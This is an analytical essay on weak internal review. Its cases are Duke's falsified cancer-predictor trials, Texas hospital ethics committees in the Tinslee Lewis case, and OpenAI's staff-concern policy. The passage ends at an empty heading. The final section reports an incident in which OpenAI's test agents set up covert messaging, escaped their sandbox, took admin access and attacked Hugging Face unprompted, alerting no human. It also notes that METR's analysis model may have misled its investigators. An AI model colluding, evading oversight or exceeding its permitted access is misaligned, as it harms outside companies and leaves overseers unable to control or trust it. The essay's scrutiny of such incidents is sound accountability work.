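Keith Baggerly and Kevin Coombes, biostatisticians at MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas, describe the method in *Deriving chemosensitivity from cell lines* (2009). The Duke team started with a standard set of lab-grown cancer cells whose responses to every chemotherapy drug in use were already public. For each drug, it picked the most sensitive and most resistant cells. It then looked for the genes whose activity differed most between the two groups, and used them to build a model that would label a patient's tumour as sensitive or resistant. For one drug, the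 team chose 45 genes by comparing 15 kinds of cell.

One paper suggested that using the model to choose between two drug combinations might have raised the response rate among breast cancer patients from 44% to 70%. In 2007 and 2008 Duke began three trials that used the predictions to choose drugs for people with lung or breast cancer, and more than 100 patients enrolled. The Cancer Letter's *Misconduct Expert Dissects Duke Scandal* (2015) quotes the consent form, which told patients that the predictor had seemed about 80% accurate in initial studies.

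### Reversed labels and shifted rows

Doctors at MD Anderson wanted to use the method, so Baggerly and Coombes tried to reproduce it. Because the published description was too vague to follow, they had to work backwards from the data the Duke team had posted online.

The Duke team reported testing its model for the drug doxorubicin on samples from 122 patients, 23 sensitive to the drug and 99 resistant. The public database it cited listed 94 sensitive patients and 28 resistant. Somebody seemed to have swapped the labels. A model built on swapped labels would tend to recommend a drug for the patients least likely to benefit from it.

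The Duke team then posted a fuller file, in which only 84 of the 122 test samples were distinct. One sample appeared four times, labelled sensitive once and resistant three times. In the gene lists for two other drugs, cisplatin and pemetrexed, the entries were off by one row, so the lists named the wrong genes. Even after correcting this error, Baggerly and Coombes could not derive four of the cisplatin genes from the data. The Duke team had cited those four genes as a biological reason to believe the model.

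Potti and Nevins admitted some errors but called them clerical, and said the model had since succeeded on new data. Three medical journals rejected letters from the critics, who finally published their full analysis in a statistics journal in September 2009 and warned that the mistakes might be putting patients at risk.

Duke had also received an internal warning in spring 2008, when Brad Perez, a medical student in Potti's laboratory, gave administrators a detailed memo about the unreliable research and took his name off four papers. The administrators sent him back to Nevins, who had co-written the research and co-founded a company to sell it. Nevins promised to recheck the work but apparently did not. The public learned of the memo only in January 2015, when The Cancer Letter published *Duke Officials Silenced Med Student Who Reported Trouble in Anil Potti’s Lab*.

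### The outside review

In 2009 the National Cancer Institute (NCI), the federal agency that funds much US cancer research, rejected a proposal for a new trial using six of Duke's predictors. It then noticed that Duke was already using similar predictors on patients and contacted the university in September. Duke suspended its three trials in October.

Duke's IRB commissioned a review by two outside statisticians, and the NCI suggested names. The Institute of Medicine's *Evolution of Translational Omics* (2012), which the NCI and Duke requested after the trials collapsed, describes the review. Duke kept the reviewers' identities confidential so that they could judge without fear of reprisal, and meant to give them "unfettered access" to the data and software. It asked them whether the Duke researchers had adequately addressed the errors that Baggerly and Coombes had originally reported, and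 whether the methods remained valid.

In early November, during the review, new data on the cisplatin and pemetrexed predictors appeared on a Duke website. Baggerly found that all the samples used to validate the predictors had the wrong labels, and sent Duke a report on 9 November. In his covering letter, reproduced in The Cancer Letter (2011), he listed wrong sensitivity, sample and gene labels, and warned that these errors "could lead to assignment of patients to the wrong treatment".

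Sally Kornbluth, Duke's vice dean for research, received the report, and Duke shared it with Nevins, a scientist whose work was under review. He asked the university to withhold it from the reviewers, and Duke's leaders agreed.

In December the reviewers concluded that the approaches in the trials were "viable and likely to succeed", although they also said they could find no description of the methods detailed enough to replicate the published findings. One of the three trials was using the pemetrexed predictor to choose treatment for lung cancer patients, but the reviewers agreed with Nevins and Potti that the predictor endangered nobody because no trial used it. The Institute of Medicine took this as a sign that the two researchers had been able to mislead the reviewers directly.

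Duke restarted the trials in early 2010 and cited the review as a reason for greater confidence in the method. It at first refused to show Baggerly and Coombes the reviewers' report, calling it confidential, according to Times Higher Education's *Systems failure*. The NCI released the report that spring in response to a freedom of information request.

### How capable reviewers can get it wrong

Neither the Institute of Medicine nor a later National Academies report found that the two statisticians were biased or incompetent. The statisticians relied on data from the Duke researchers, and false data can make a useless method look good.

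One data set that the Duke team used to support its doxorubicin predictor shows how hard altered data can be to detect. It covered 133 breast cancer patients from MD Anderson, of whom 34 had responded to treatment and 99 had not. Duke's version had the same totals but reversed the results of 24 patients, 12 in each direction, so counting the responders would not have revealed the errors. The predictor failed on the accurate data but appeared to work on Duke's version. To catch the problem, a reviewer would have had to compare the two files patient by patient.

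Adding reviewers doesn't solve this problem. If three reviewers each have an independent 30% chance of missing a fault, the chance that they all miss it is only 2.7%. But all three will miss it if they work from the same altered file and the fault is visible only in the original records. Paying reviewers through a trust, as Meta does, doesn't solve the problem either, because it protects them from financial pressure but not from bad evidence. Microsoft's first review may have failed in a similar way, if employees in Israel held back what they knew.

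The Institute of Medicine also doubted whether Duke had encouraged the reviewers to investigate thoroughly enough, since a proper examination would probably have taken four to six weeks of intensive work. Kornbluth later said the outcome would have been different if Duke had told the reviewers to consult Baggerly or Lisa McShane, the NCI statistician who had been examining the predictors.

### Duke's explanation and its interests

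In January 2011, Duke officials admitted withholding data from the reviewers (Samuel Reich, 2011, *Cancer trial errors revealed*). Kornbluth and Michael Cuffe, the vice president for medical affairs, said they had wanted to let the data and publications "speak for themselves" without biasing the reviewers for or against anyone. Kornbluth said the aim was to be completely fair to Potti, not to protect him. They had not realised that the data were flawed, and Cuffe said he would forward "every shred" of evidence next time, according to The Duke Chronicle's *Report shows review of Potti research was based on flawed data* (2011).

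This makes some sense, because reviewers who analyse data before reading anyone else's conclusions are less likely to copy them. But Duke had asked these reviewers whether its researchers had answered Baggerly and Coombes, and they could hardly judge that without knowing the critics' latest objections. The reviewers also seem to have heard from Nevins and Potti. Duke could have asked them to finish their own analysis and then read Baggerly's report, which listed specific errors they could have checked. It is also hard to see how Duke's leaders missed the flaws in the data, since the covering letter numbered them in a list.

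Duke had a stake in the outcome of its review. It had applied for patents on the research and featured Potti in an advertisement. In early 2009 it began negotiating a licence with a company set up to market the predictors, and the agreement was in place by January 2010, about when the trials restarted. Kornbluth told the Institute of Medicine that she had not known of these financial conflicts at the time. Robert Califf, another senior Duke official, acknowledged that the university worried about its reputation and felt it had to be especially careful when assessing the work of an esteemed senior colleague.

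None of this proves that Duke withheld the report for money, because too much trust in Nevins would explain the decision about as well. Duke had also let its genomics institute run the trials outside the cancer centre's usual system of checks, which the Institute of Medicine thought would have caught or prevented many of the problems.

### The collapse

In April 2010 the NCI discovered that it was partly paying for one of the trials, which gave it grounds to demand the data and computer code. It could not reproduce the cisplatin results, and on 29 June it told Duke's researchers and leaders to find the original records.

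On 16 July, The Cancer Letter reported that Potti had falsely claimed to be a Rhodes scholar. Three days later, 31 statisticians and bioinformatics experts wrote to the NCI about the trials, and Duke suspended the trials again that week. William Barry, a Duke statistician, compared the cisplatin data that the NCI had received with the original measurements and found differences. With the correct values, the predictor no longer appeared to work. Nevins finally examined the data too. According to The Cancer Letter, he later testified that he needed less than an hour to find "abundantly clear" manipulation.

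Duke ended the trials over the following months, and Potti resigned in November. Baggerly and Coombes pointed out in The Cancer Letter that the first retraction cited "the exact problems" they had reported a year earlier.

A false line on a CV is not evidence of whether a cancer model works. Harold Varmus, then the NCI's director, told The Cancer Letter that the CV mattered only because it drew attention to the scientific problem. In the newsletter's view, the trials stopped only because of the CV story. After reading the NCI's internal documents, Baggerly and Coombes concluded that the agency had been close to stopping the trials anyway. They may be right, but without the story, more patients could have enrolled before the agency acted.

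In *Findings of Research Misconduct* (2015), the federal Office of Research Integrity found that Potti had reversed the results of the 24 breast cancer patients and changed the cisplatin data supplied to the NCI. He had also told the government in a grant application that 6 of 33 patients had responded to a drug, when only 4 had enrolled and none had responded. Potti neither admitted nor denied the findings. The office relied partly on Duke's misconduct investigation, so the university did eventually rule against one of its researchers, but by then he had left and the ruling threatened no active trial. The federal findings covered Potti's conduct, not Duke's handling of the outside review.

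Duke maintained that the patients were not harmed, because they all received standard chemotherapy. But doctors in the trials were choosing among standard treatments, and a reversed label could have led them to give a patient the less effective one. In May 2015, Duke settled a lawsuit by the families of eight patients on undisclosed terms.

### A second inquiry without all the evidence

The Institute of Medicine's committee did not work for Duke, but it also relied on what Duke's officials told it. Califf testified that Duke had contacted 162 of Potti's co-authors and that none had raised concerns before then. This was technically correct because Perez, who had complained, had taken his name off the papers and so was no longer a co-author. Officials also said nobody had reported the problems to the right university leaders through Duke's whistleblowing channels. In emails obtained by The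 Cancer Letter, Kornbluth discussed the Perez complaint in October 2010, before the committee first met.

The committee's chairman, Gilbert Omenn, said at the outset that it was "not an investigative body." Its 2012 report therefore criticised Potti's co-authors for their silence without mentioning the student who had spoken up. The National Academies' *Fostering Integrity in Research* (2017) concluded that Duke had given the committee "incomplete or factually unsupportable" statements.

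### Checking by reproduction

Baggerly and Coombes answered the central question, whether the data were sound, better than either inquiry did, because Duke did not control all their evidence. The measurements on the laboratory cells were public, as were the data for many of the patients. When the Duke team posted a file without naming its samples or genes, Baggerly and Coombes matched all 8,958 rows to the public records, worked out which cells the team had used, and found that the labels were reversed. They published their code, so a sceptical reader could repeat the analysis.

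This kind of check is slow, and few people would spend four years on it. It also fails when the data are private. The Duke team had built another model, which predicted whether lung cancer would return, but Baggerly and Coombes could not test it properly because they lacked information such as how long the patients had survived. The NCI could demand the data and code, and it found that the version of the model it had relied on to approve a trial was unstable. It had the model removed from that trial.

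Disputes about AI systems often resemble the lung cancer case. Outsiders can rerun a published test on a model that anyone can download. But if the claim concerns a company's private model or internal logs, even skilled and persistent critics need the company's cooperation or help from someone who can compel it to hand over the originals.

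## Hospital ethics committees that decide treatment disputes in Texas

The statisticians who reviewed Duke's cancer model could only advise the university. In Texas, a hospital's own ethics committee can settle a dispute between the hospital's doctors and a patient's family, and the patient may die as a result. These disputes usually begin when the doctors want to stop life-sustaining treatment, such as a ventilator or dialysis, and the family wants it to continue. Since 1999, the Texas Advance Directives Act has let the doctors stop treatment if the committee agrees with them and no other provider will take the patient.

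The law combines a deadline, a compulsory committee review and probable legal immunity at the end of the process. According to *Medical futility in Texas*, no other American state has combined all three.

### How the procedure works

The procedure in section 166.046 of the state's health code starts when the doctor in charge of a patient's care refuses to follow the family's decision. An ethics or medical committee must review the refusal. The doctor may not sit on the committee, and the hospital must give the patient life-sustaining treatment during the review. The family receives notice of the meeting, may attend, and gets a written explanation of the decision.

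If the committee agrees with the doctor, the hospital must help look for another doctor or hospital willing to continue the treatment, and the patient pays for the move. If nobody accepts the patient before the deadline, the hospital may withdraw the treatment. It must still relieve pain and, in most cases, provide food and water through tubes.

Nobody can sue, prosecute or discipline a doctor or hospital for a decision reached in this way. The immunity depends on following the steps, and it holds even if the medical judgement was wrong. The law professor Thaddeus Pope points out in *Procedural Due Process and Intramural Hospital Dispute Resolution Mechanisms* (2016) that hospitals may also refuse treatment without using the procedure. But then their protection depends on meeting the professional standard of care, which is hard to define in intensive care.

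Under Section 166.046, a court can give the family more time if it finds a reasonable expectation that another provider will take the patient, but it cannot review whether the committee was right. The section also provides no appeal to another committee of the kind Canadian researchers have when a research ethics board turns them down.

### The 2023 amendments

In 2023 legislators rewrote much of the procedure. The bill's supporters included both Texas Right to Life and the state's hospital and medical associations, according to the Texas Catholic Conference of Bishops' *SUPPORT HB 3162*. The table compares the old rules with the new ones. The old rules are as Birdwell describes them in a 2020 appeals court ruling, *T.L. v. Cook Children's Medical Center*, and the new ones are from the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 3162* (2023).

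| | Before September 2023 | Since September 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of the meeting | 48 hours | 7 days |
| The family's part in it | May attend | May also speak, respond to information about the patient, and bring close relatives and up to four others, including a lawyer and a doctor |
| Who the members are | No duty to tell the family | Written list of first names, initials and job titles |
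| Standard | "Medically inappropriate", with no definition | Five factors that the committee must consider |
| Written decision | An explanation | The reasoning, the patient's main conditions, and the hospitals that refused a transfer, with any reasons they gave |
| Time to find another provider | 10 days | 25 days |
| Court's role | More time only | More time only |
| Reports to the state | None | One for each case |

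The five factors are whether the treatment would prolong dying or hasten death, cause severe pain that outweighs its benefit, seriously worsen another life-threatening problem, fit the prevailing standard of care, or go against the patient's documented wishes. The committee may not judge the patient's quality of life, but under the law a decision based on any of the five factors does not count as such a judgement, which narrows the ban.

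The 25 days can also start later if an operation to insert a breathing or feeding tube would make another hospital more likely to accept the patient. The new procedure applies only to patients who cannot make or communicate their own decisions.

These are improvements. A family with a week's notice has some chance of finding a doctor who disagrees with the hospital, and a family that knows the reasons can try to answer them. But every member of the committee may still be a hospital employee. The law sets no standard of proof and does not mention any right to question the attending doctor. The treating doctors and the family must leave before the committee deliberates.

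### How often committees side with the doctors

Robert Fine, a doctor at Baylor University Medical Center in Dallas, and Thomas Mayo, a lawyer, helped write the law and published the first figures on its use, from Baylor, in *Resolution of futility by due process* (2003). According to Pope, Baylor had 36 disputes over futile treatment in the law's first 16 months. In 29, the family soon agreed to stop treatment. Five went through the formal procedure. Three of those families gave way after reading the committee's report, and the other two patients died during the ten-day wait. This implies that the committee backed the doctors in all five cases.

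Pope also collected later figures. Sixteen large hospitals reported 974 disputes but used the procedure in only 65 and withdrew treatment in 27. In a survey of 200 hospitals covering the law's first five years, 78 patients were still alive when the waiting period ended. The committees had ruled for the doctors, which permits withdrawing treatment but does not require it, and the hospitals stopped treating 33 of these patients and continued to treat the other 45.

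Memorial Hermann, a Houston hospital, reported 34 cases between 2000 and 2013. Its ethics committee agreed with the doctor in 30 of them, or 88%.

Committees may agree with doctors at a high rate because the doctors chose their cases well. Doctors usually turn to the committee after weeks or months of talks, and often after colleagues have reached the same view. If they were right in 90% of the cases they referred, a committee that never made a mistake would side with them 90% of the time. A committee would reach the same rate if doctors were right in only 60% of cases and it sided with them in all of those and in three-quarters of the others. It is therefore impossible to tell from the rate alone whether a committee is careful or biased, just as it is impossible to measure Meta's errors from the Oversight Board's overturn rate.

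The four disagreements at Memorial Hermann show that its committee did not automatically approve every case. Learning more would require doctors from other hospitals to review a sample of the files without knowing the committee's decisions. None of the Texas figures come from such a review.

Patients' later health also does little to show whether a committee decided correctly. A patient's decline will probably reveal a mistaken order to continue treatment. But when a committee wrongly allows treatment to stop, the patient usually dies, as the doctors predicted, and nobody finds out what would have happened if treatment had continued.

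The figures also leave out families who give in early. Pope calls this the law's "shadow effect". A family that expects to lose before the committee may agree to stop treatment without a meeting, and the hospital will then record a consensual decision. Some of the 29 Baylor families may have been persuaded by the medical evidence and others by the prospect of a ten-day deadline.

Even if every hospital complies, the state's new reports will not show how often ethics committees agree with doctors, because hospitals must report whether the committee met and what happened to the patient, but not what the committee decided. Texas Health and Human Services' *Medical Ethics Committee Reporting* (2025) records that no hospital filed a report between September and December 2023. We can infer almost nothing from this about the number of disputes, because a hospital has 180 days to report after it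 notifies a family. One that notified a family on the day the law took effect had until late February 2024.

### Tinslee Lewis

In February 2019 Trinity Lewis gave birth to a daughter, Tinslee, about eight weeks early. The baby's heart was so enlarged that it filled 90% of her chest, and her lungs were underdeveloped. Cook Children's Medical Center, a private non-profit hospital in Fort Worth, operated on her several times. From July she needed a ventilator continuously and was deeply sedated. Even a nappy change could set off a crisis that might kill her.

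Tinslee's doctors concluded that more surgery would not help her and that treatment was making her suffer. Some nurses chose their shifts to avoid caring for her. Her mother, who had a strong religious faith, believed there was a solution the doctors had not seen, and she did not agree that Tinslee was suffering in the way they described.

On Friday 25 October the chair of the hospital's ethics committee wrote to tell Tinslee's mother that the committee would meet the following Wednesday. The chair and a colleague had already talked to her about Tinslee's condition, but neither had mentioned withdrawing treatment. Twenty-two of the committee's 25 members attended, and 19 of them worked for the hospital, though none had treated Tinslee. They heard from the attending doctor, the mother and the grandfather. After deliberating in private for 30 to 45 minutes, they agreed unanimously with the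 doctor.

The committee heard no medical opinion from outside the hospital. The chair later testified that the committee had no written standard of proof and did not usually allow families to bring a medical expert. She denied that it was a rubber stamp and said that doctors used the procedure perhaps once a year.

The committee's decision had some independent support. Boston Children's Hospital and Texas Children's Hospital in Houston had already studied Tinslee's records, agreed that further surgery would not help, and refused to take her. A hospital in Dallas also declined. Doctors at these hospitals had no colleagues at Cook Children's to protect. But the hospitals were deciding whether to accept her as a patient, not whether Cook Children's should stop treating her.

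Trinity Lewis sued on the last day of the ten-day period. A judge temporarily ordered the hospital to continue treatment, but in January 2020 the trial court denied her request to keep that protection in place until a full trial. She appealed.

### Due process, and whether it applies to a private hospital

Due process is the constitutional rule that a government must use a fair procedure before it takes someone's life, liberty or property. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), a case about welfare payments, the US Supreme Court required an opportunity to present evidence and question witnesses, an impartial decision-maker, and a statement of reasons. Other cases require adequate notice. These requirements are a good checklist for any body that rules on disputes, and they overlap with Fuller's account of adjudication.

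In July 2020 the appeals court ruled two to one for Lewis. Birdwell, writing for the majority, found that Lewis had probably received neither reasonable notice nor a meaningful hearing. She had little more than two working days to prepare for a meeting about complex medical evidence. She could attend and give her opinion, but had no real chance to find a specialist who might contradict the doctors. The committee also had no objective standard to apply.

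Birdwell compared her position with that of a doctor whose conduct is under review. Before a hospital committee can discipline a doctor, the doctor is entitled to at least 30 days' notice of a hearing, a lawyer, a record of the proceedings and a chance to question witnesses. So if Cook Children's had reviewed the attending doctor's decision about Tinslee as a disciplinary matter, he would have had far more protection than she did.

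The constitutional rule normally binds governments, not private hospitals. The majority held that Cook Children's had acted for the state because the law let it overrule a parent to protect a child and decide what counts as a lawful way of dying, powers that traditionally belong to the state alone.

Dissenting in *T.L. v. Cook Children's Medical Center*, Gabriel (2020) replied that a state may have an interest in a decision without being responsible for it. In 1982 the US Supreme Court had held that private nursing homes did not act for the state when they decided how much care their patients needed. In her view, the Texas law set out how hospitals could earn immunity but left the medical judgement to them. She gave no opinion on whether the procedure was fair. Her argument was strong in 2020 but is a little weaker now that the state tells committees which factors to consider.

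The ruling granted a temporary injunction, which kept Tinslee on life support until a trial. It did not strike down the law, although the Texas Attorney General's *Brief of the State of Texas as Amicus Curiae* had asked the trial court to do so. Lewis had complained that the committee consisted largely of hospital employees, but the judges instead decided the appeal on notice, the hearing and the standard of proof. Cook Children's Medical Center (2020) asked the US Supreme Court to take the case, and the Court declined in January 2021.

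Meanwhile the treatment continued and Tinslee slowly improved. In April 2022 she went home with a portable ventilator. Her attending doctor had testified that she would probably not survive another six months even with treatment.

The prediction was wrong, but it may have been reasonable on the evidence available in 2019, since specialists elsewhere had also seen no surgical way to help her. A more independent panel would probably have reached the same conclusion that October. The court order gave her time, which turned out to matter more than who decided the case. One patient's survival is also weak evidence of how often committees are mistaken, because others in her position might have gone through two more years of painful treatment and died anyway.

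### A hospital judging its own dispute

Pope objects that the committee deciding the dispute belongs to the hospital, whose doctors are one side of it. He takes no side on whether doctors should be allowed to stop treatment without a family's consent. He treats due process as a measure of fairness whether or not the Constitution applies, and by that measure he found the Texas law "far more efficient than it is fair". An AI company's complaints procedure could be measured in the same way.

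He tested it on neutrality, appeal, notice, reasons and criteria, among other things. The 2023 amendments did a good deal to improve notice, reasons and criteria, but almost nothing to improve neutrality or appeal. This is not surprising, because giving notice and reasons takes a hospital some time and paperwork, while an independent judge or an appeal could mean it loses the dispute.

Robert Truog, a professor at Harvard Medical School, considers laws like the one in Texas unnecessary and dangerous (reported in Pope 2010). Other critics, cited in Pope's later article, have observed that Texas gives more protection to a tenant facing eviction than to a patient in a treatment dispute.

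The law's drafters have serious arguments in its defence. Before 1999, a doctor who believed that treatment was only prolonging a patient's suffering had to continue it or risk a lawsuit, and most continued. Fine, Whitfield and colleagues (2005), in *Medical Futility in the NICU*, argue that the procedure resolves such conflicts in a timely way and could be a model for other states. Lawsuits, by contrast, are slow, expensive and public. According to *Texas act formalizes ethics committee role in disputes*, Fine and Mayo also wanted families and doctors to work together rather than as adversaries. Pope also quotes a defence of the law as imperfect but better than the alternatives.

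Clinicians have their own stake in these disputes. The nurses who avoided Tinslee's bedside did so because they thought they were hurting a child for no benefit, not to save the hospital money. Giving a family the right to demand treatment also means requiring particular people to provide it.

These reasons justify a quick, private procedure run by people who understand medicine, and protection for doctors who follow it, but they are much weaker grounds for letting the hospital choose the judges. A regional panel of doctors, nurses and lay members from other institutions could meet just as quickly, and doctors who followed its decisions could have the same immunity. The main argument for an in-house committee is that its members can easily talk to the staff and see the records, but in Tinslee's case the committee relied on a presentation from the attending doctor, which he could have given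 to outsiders.

### Ontario's outside tribunal

Pope names Ontario's Consent and Capacity Board as the other notable system for these disputes. The provincial government appoints the members of this tribunal, who include lawyers, doctors and members of the public. Ontario doctors who want to withdraw life support need consent from the patient or from a substitute decision-maker, usually a relative. The law requires the substitute to follow the patient's known wishes or, if nobody knows them, the patient's best interests. If doctors think the substitute is not doing this, they can ask the board to rule.

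The Supreme Court of Canada confirmed this arrangement in *Cuthbertson v. Rasouli* (2013). Hassan Rasouli had suffered severe brain damage from an infection after surgery at a Toronto hospital in 2010. His doctors wanted to take him off a ventilator, and his wife, Parichehr Salasel, refused. The doctors argued that they did not need consent to stop something that offered no medical benefit. The court held, by five votes to two, that withdrawing life support in such a case counted as treatment under Ontario law, so the doctors needed either Salasel's consent or a ruling from the board. The court did not decide whether Rasouli should stay on the ventilator.

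A Texas hospital can act unless the family finds another provider or a judge intervenes. In Ontario, the doctors must first bring the case to a board outside the hospital and persuade it. The board can order a relative to consent, so families do not have a veto, but either side can appeal its decision to a court on the facts as well as the law.

The outside tribunal need not be slower than a hospital committee at the first stage. Ontario law requires the tribunal to begin a hearing within seven days of the application, unless the parties agree to wait, and to decide within a day of the hearing's end. A Texas hospital must now give a family seven days' notice before its own committee meets, unless the family agrees to less, and then wait another 25 days before withdrawing treatment.

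Appeals can make Ontario's system slow. A party has seven days to appeal, and the court case can then add weeks or months, during which the patient normally stays on life support. Rasouli's case took more than two years to go through the courts, and he remained on life support throughout. Most disputes should be much quicker, because his case tested what the law meant. If the doctors in an appealed case are right, the patient gets a fairer process but also a longer period of treatment that does no good and may cause pain.

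In both places the patient normally receives treatment during the review, because a mistaken withdrawal is irreversible. AI companies, by contrast, usually let the possible harm continue while they review it. Microsoft continued to serve the Israeli military during its first review, and Google kept LaMDA running while its executives considered Lemoine's memo. When a company leaves a disputed system in use, a slow review mostly hurts the people the system may be harming, and the company has less reason to hurry.

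## OpenAI's procedure for staff concerns and the Hugging Face inquiry

In January 2026 OpenAI published its procedure for employees who think its AI is unsafe. Six months later, AI agents it was testing broke into the servers of another company, Hugging Face, and OpenAI invited three outside researchers to examine how the agents had behaved. The researchers learned a great deal about the agents, but OpenAI excluded its own conduct from their inquiry. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed the employee who had been their technical contact. The company and the employee dispute the reasons.

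### Two tracks for staff concerns

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) applies to employees, contractors and anyone else who works for the company, and it separates misconduct from AI safety concerns. Misconduct mostly means breaking a law or a company policy, for example through fraud, harassment or leaks. An AI safety concern is a good-faith worry that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, other people or society.

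OpenAI investigates credible reports of misconduct. It aims to acknowledge a report within two business days, checks for conflicts of interest and assigns an investigator. The investigator collects documents, interviews the people involved and tries to determine whether anyone broke a law or policy, then agrees on the outcome with the appropriate manager. OpenAI may also notify its board's audit committee. For some kinds of complaint, it may contact the employee about a month after closing the case to ask about retaliation.

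OpenAI prefers staff to raise safety concerns in ordinary meetings about research and product launches. Anyone who is uncomfortable doing that, or thinks the issue needs more attention, can go to the Compliance team, anonymously if they wish. Compliance discusses the concern with experts in the subject. It may then decide that the appropriate people have already dealt with the concern or are doing so. Otherwise it may refer the concern to senior leaders, to the Safety Advisory Group (an internal group that reviews serious risks) or to the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC). Compliance can refer a concern to senior leaders alone, so some concerns may never reach the board.

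| | Misconduct | AI safety concern |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Did anyone break a law or policy? | Are the right people deciding, with enough information? |
| Check for conflicts of interest | Before OpenAI assigns the case | None stated |
| Method | Documents and interviews | Discussion with experts |
| Deadline for an update | 30 days, with exceptions | None stated |
| What the employee hears | The outcome, within legal and privacy limits | That the review has ended, and the outcome where appropriate |

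OpenAI says openly that the safety review is "not considered a formal investigation" and that some employees will remain dissatisfied. Compliance never has to decide whether a concern is correct. An employee who believes a model is dangerous may learn that the right executives considered the danger, which can be true even if they misjudged it. The review is advisory, and it's a reasonable way to get information to busy people. But closing a concern this way does not show that it was unfounded, and the policy offers no appeal to a different body.

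The boundary between the tracks is also hard to apply. OpenAI lists failure to comply with its Preparedness Framework, its rules for managing severe risks from AI, as a safety concern, but it counts an intentional breach of its AI safety policies as misconduct. Suppose a team releases a model without a test that the framework requires. An employee who reports this gets an investigation only if the team skipped the test on purpose, but finding that out would often take an investigation. Records can usually settle that question, so OpenAI could sensibly investigate every credible report of this kind.

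Staff may also report concerns to outside authorities, such as regulators, Congress or California's attorney general, without telling OpenAI first, and whistleblower laws protect some of these reports. OpenAI (2026) says it still forbids current and former employees to reveal trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures. Because a private research group is not one of these authorities, an employee who discusses confidential work with such a group relies on OpenAI's permission.

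### The argument from context

OpenAI prefers ordinary discussion because, in its words, judging a safety concern "can be a high context endeavor". This is often true. A test result that alarms a newcomer may be harmless if the test disabled safeguards that customers cannot turn off. Someone who knows how the model behaved last month may also be alarmed by a result that looks harmless to others. A compliance officer with no technical training could easily misjudge either result.

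The people who know most about a system are usually those who built it, tested it or approved its release. If Compliance asks them whether a concern is serious, they are reviewing their own work. OpenAI could reduce this problem by consulting experts from another team and recording who advised on each concern and what they had previously decided about the system.

The SSC is further from this daily work and has more power. When OpenAI made it an independent board committee in September 2024, its four members, including the chair, Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, were all OpenAI directors. Together with the full board, it could delay a model's release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. Axon's ethics board never had that sort of authority. But directors owe duties to the organisation they oversee, so the SSC is still internal review. It also depends on managers and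 Compliance for information, unless an employee writes to it directly.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and data. In July 2026 OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well two of its models could attack software. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which it offers to customers, and the other was a research model for internal use. OpenAI ran many copies of them as agents, programs that pursue a task with little supervision. It had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full abilities, and it meant to keep the agents off the internet. Some tasks in the test were probably impossible.

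The agents found a way to leave messages for one another and then reached the internet. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the report of the outside inquiry, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of its systems and copied some private data. No one had told them to. Agents often noted in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but METR found none that tried to alert a human.

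Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a customer, to ask whether OpenAI's own data was affected. On 19 July an alarm alerted OpenAI staff to unusual activity in the company's research systems, and they linked it to the attack the next day. OpenAI (2026) admitted responsibility on 21 July and said that the SSC was overseeing its review.

OpenAI disclosed several missed warnings in its technical report, published on 26 August, the same day as METR's. Around 26 May an internal team saw agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm, and staff traced the activity to ExploitGym but advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July staff found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal system. They closed the gaps they knew about, and testing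 resumed on 7 July. The leaders handling that incident did not realise how extensively the agents had been communicating, or why it mattered.

These events complicate OpenAI's argument about context. The staff who responded in June knew that ExploitGym was a hacking test, which may have made hacking look normal. The team that had seen the message board in May had information that the leaders needed in July. "Do the right people have enough information?" was therefore the right question to ask in early July, when those people did not have enough.

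A report to Compliance might have brought the two groups together, but it might equally have ended with an expert assuring Compliance that the testing team was handling the problem. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI's blog post accompanying the technical report, does not mention whether anyone had used the Raising Concerns Policy. In the post, OpenAI promises clearer rules on when staff must escalate a problem, which teams must respond, and who can stop a test or approve restarting it.

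### The terms of the outside inquiry

METR is a nonprofit that evaluates the abilities and risks of AI models. It sent two of its staff, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and brought in Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. The three spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits.

OpenAI chose the period the inquiry would cover, 26 June to 13 July. It said that an agent first gained administrator access to the internal system on 26 June and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July. Those dates are sensible for studying the attack itself, but they leave out the message boards of May and the days after 13 July, when agents broke further into OpenAI's own systems.

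The two sides agreed on seven questions. Six closely resembled questions METR had published the day before as a template for such inquiries. They covered which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and why, whether they hid their actions, and how they worked together. OpenAI added the seventh, which was whether the nature of the test had contributed. This was a fair question because ExploitGym's creators estimated that 30–40% of the tasks might be impossible, but answering it could also shift some attention from the models to the test.

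The inquiry did not cover three other topics on METR's published list: whether the behaviour belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security damage, the quality of OpenAI's internal investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report, except a general description of the inquiry's scope and terms. It limited the researchers to 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in their private report, so they paraphrased others. It also removed some details about how it had trained and used the main model. METR was able to state at the top of the report that, apart from the redactions it noted, OpenAI had removed nothing "important to our conclusions".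 This is a useful safeguard because readers who trust METR can learn whether something important is missing, even if they don't learn what it is. OpenAI also commented on the drafts' structure, emphasis and tone, and METR made edits in response.

METR's policy is not to take payment from companies for assessments like this, and it took none. It did accept about $400,000 in free credits for using OpenAI's models, which its policy allows. The researchers used them to analyse the evidence, so the credits were closer to research support than to a fee. A bigger problem was that the three researchers had far too much material to read themselves and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, other copies of which had taken part in the attack.

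The researchers say they could not rule out that the model had misled them, though they noticed no specific lies. They did catch ordinary errors. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of records. A third described an agent's deceptive request to change Hugging Face's code without making clear that the request was malicious. METR warns that its report may therefore be too charitable to the agents or exaggerate how well they worked together. Checking a sample of the work with another company's model would have helped, provided OpenAI was willing to share its confidential records with that company.

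### How fuller data changed the findings

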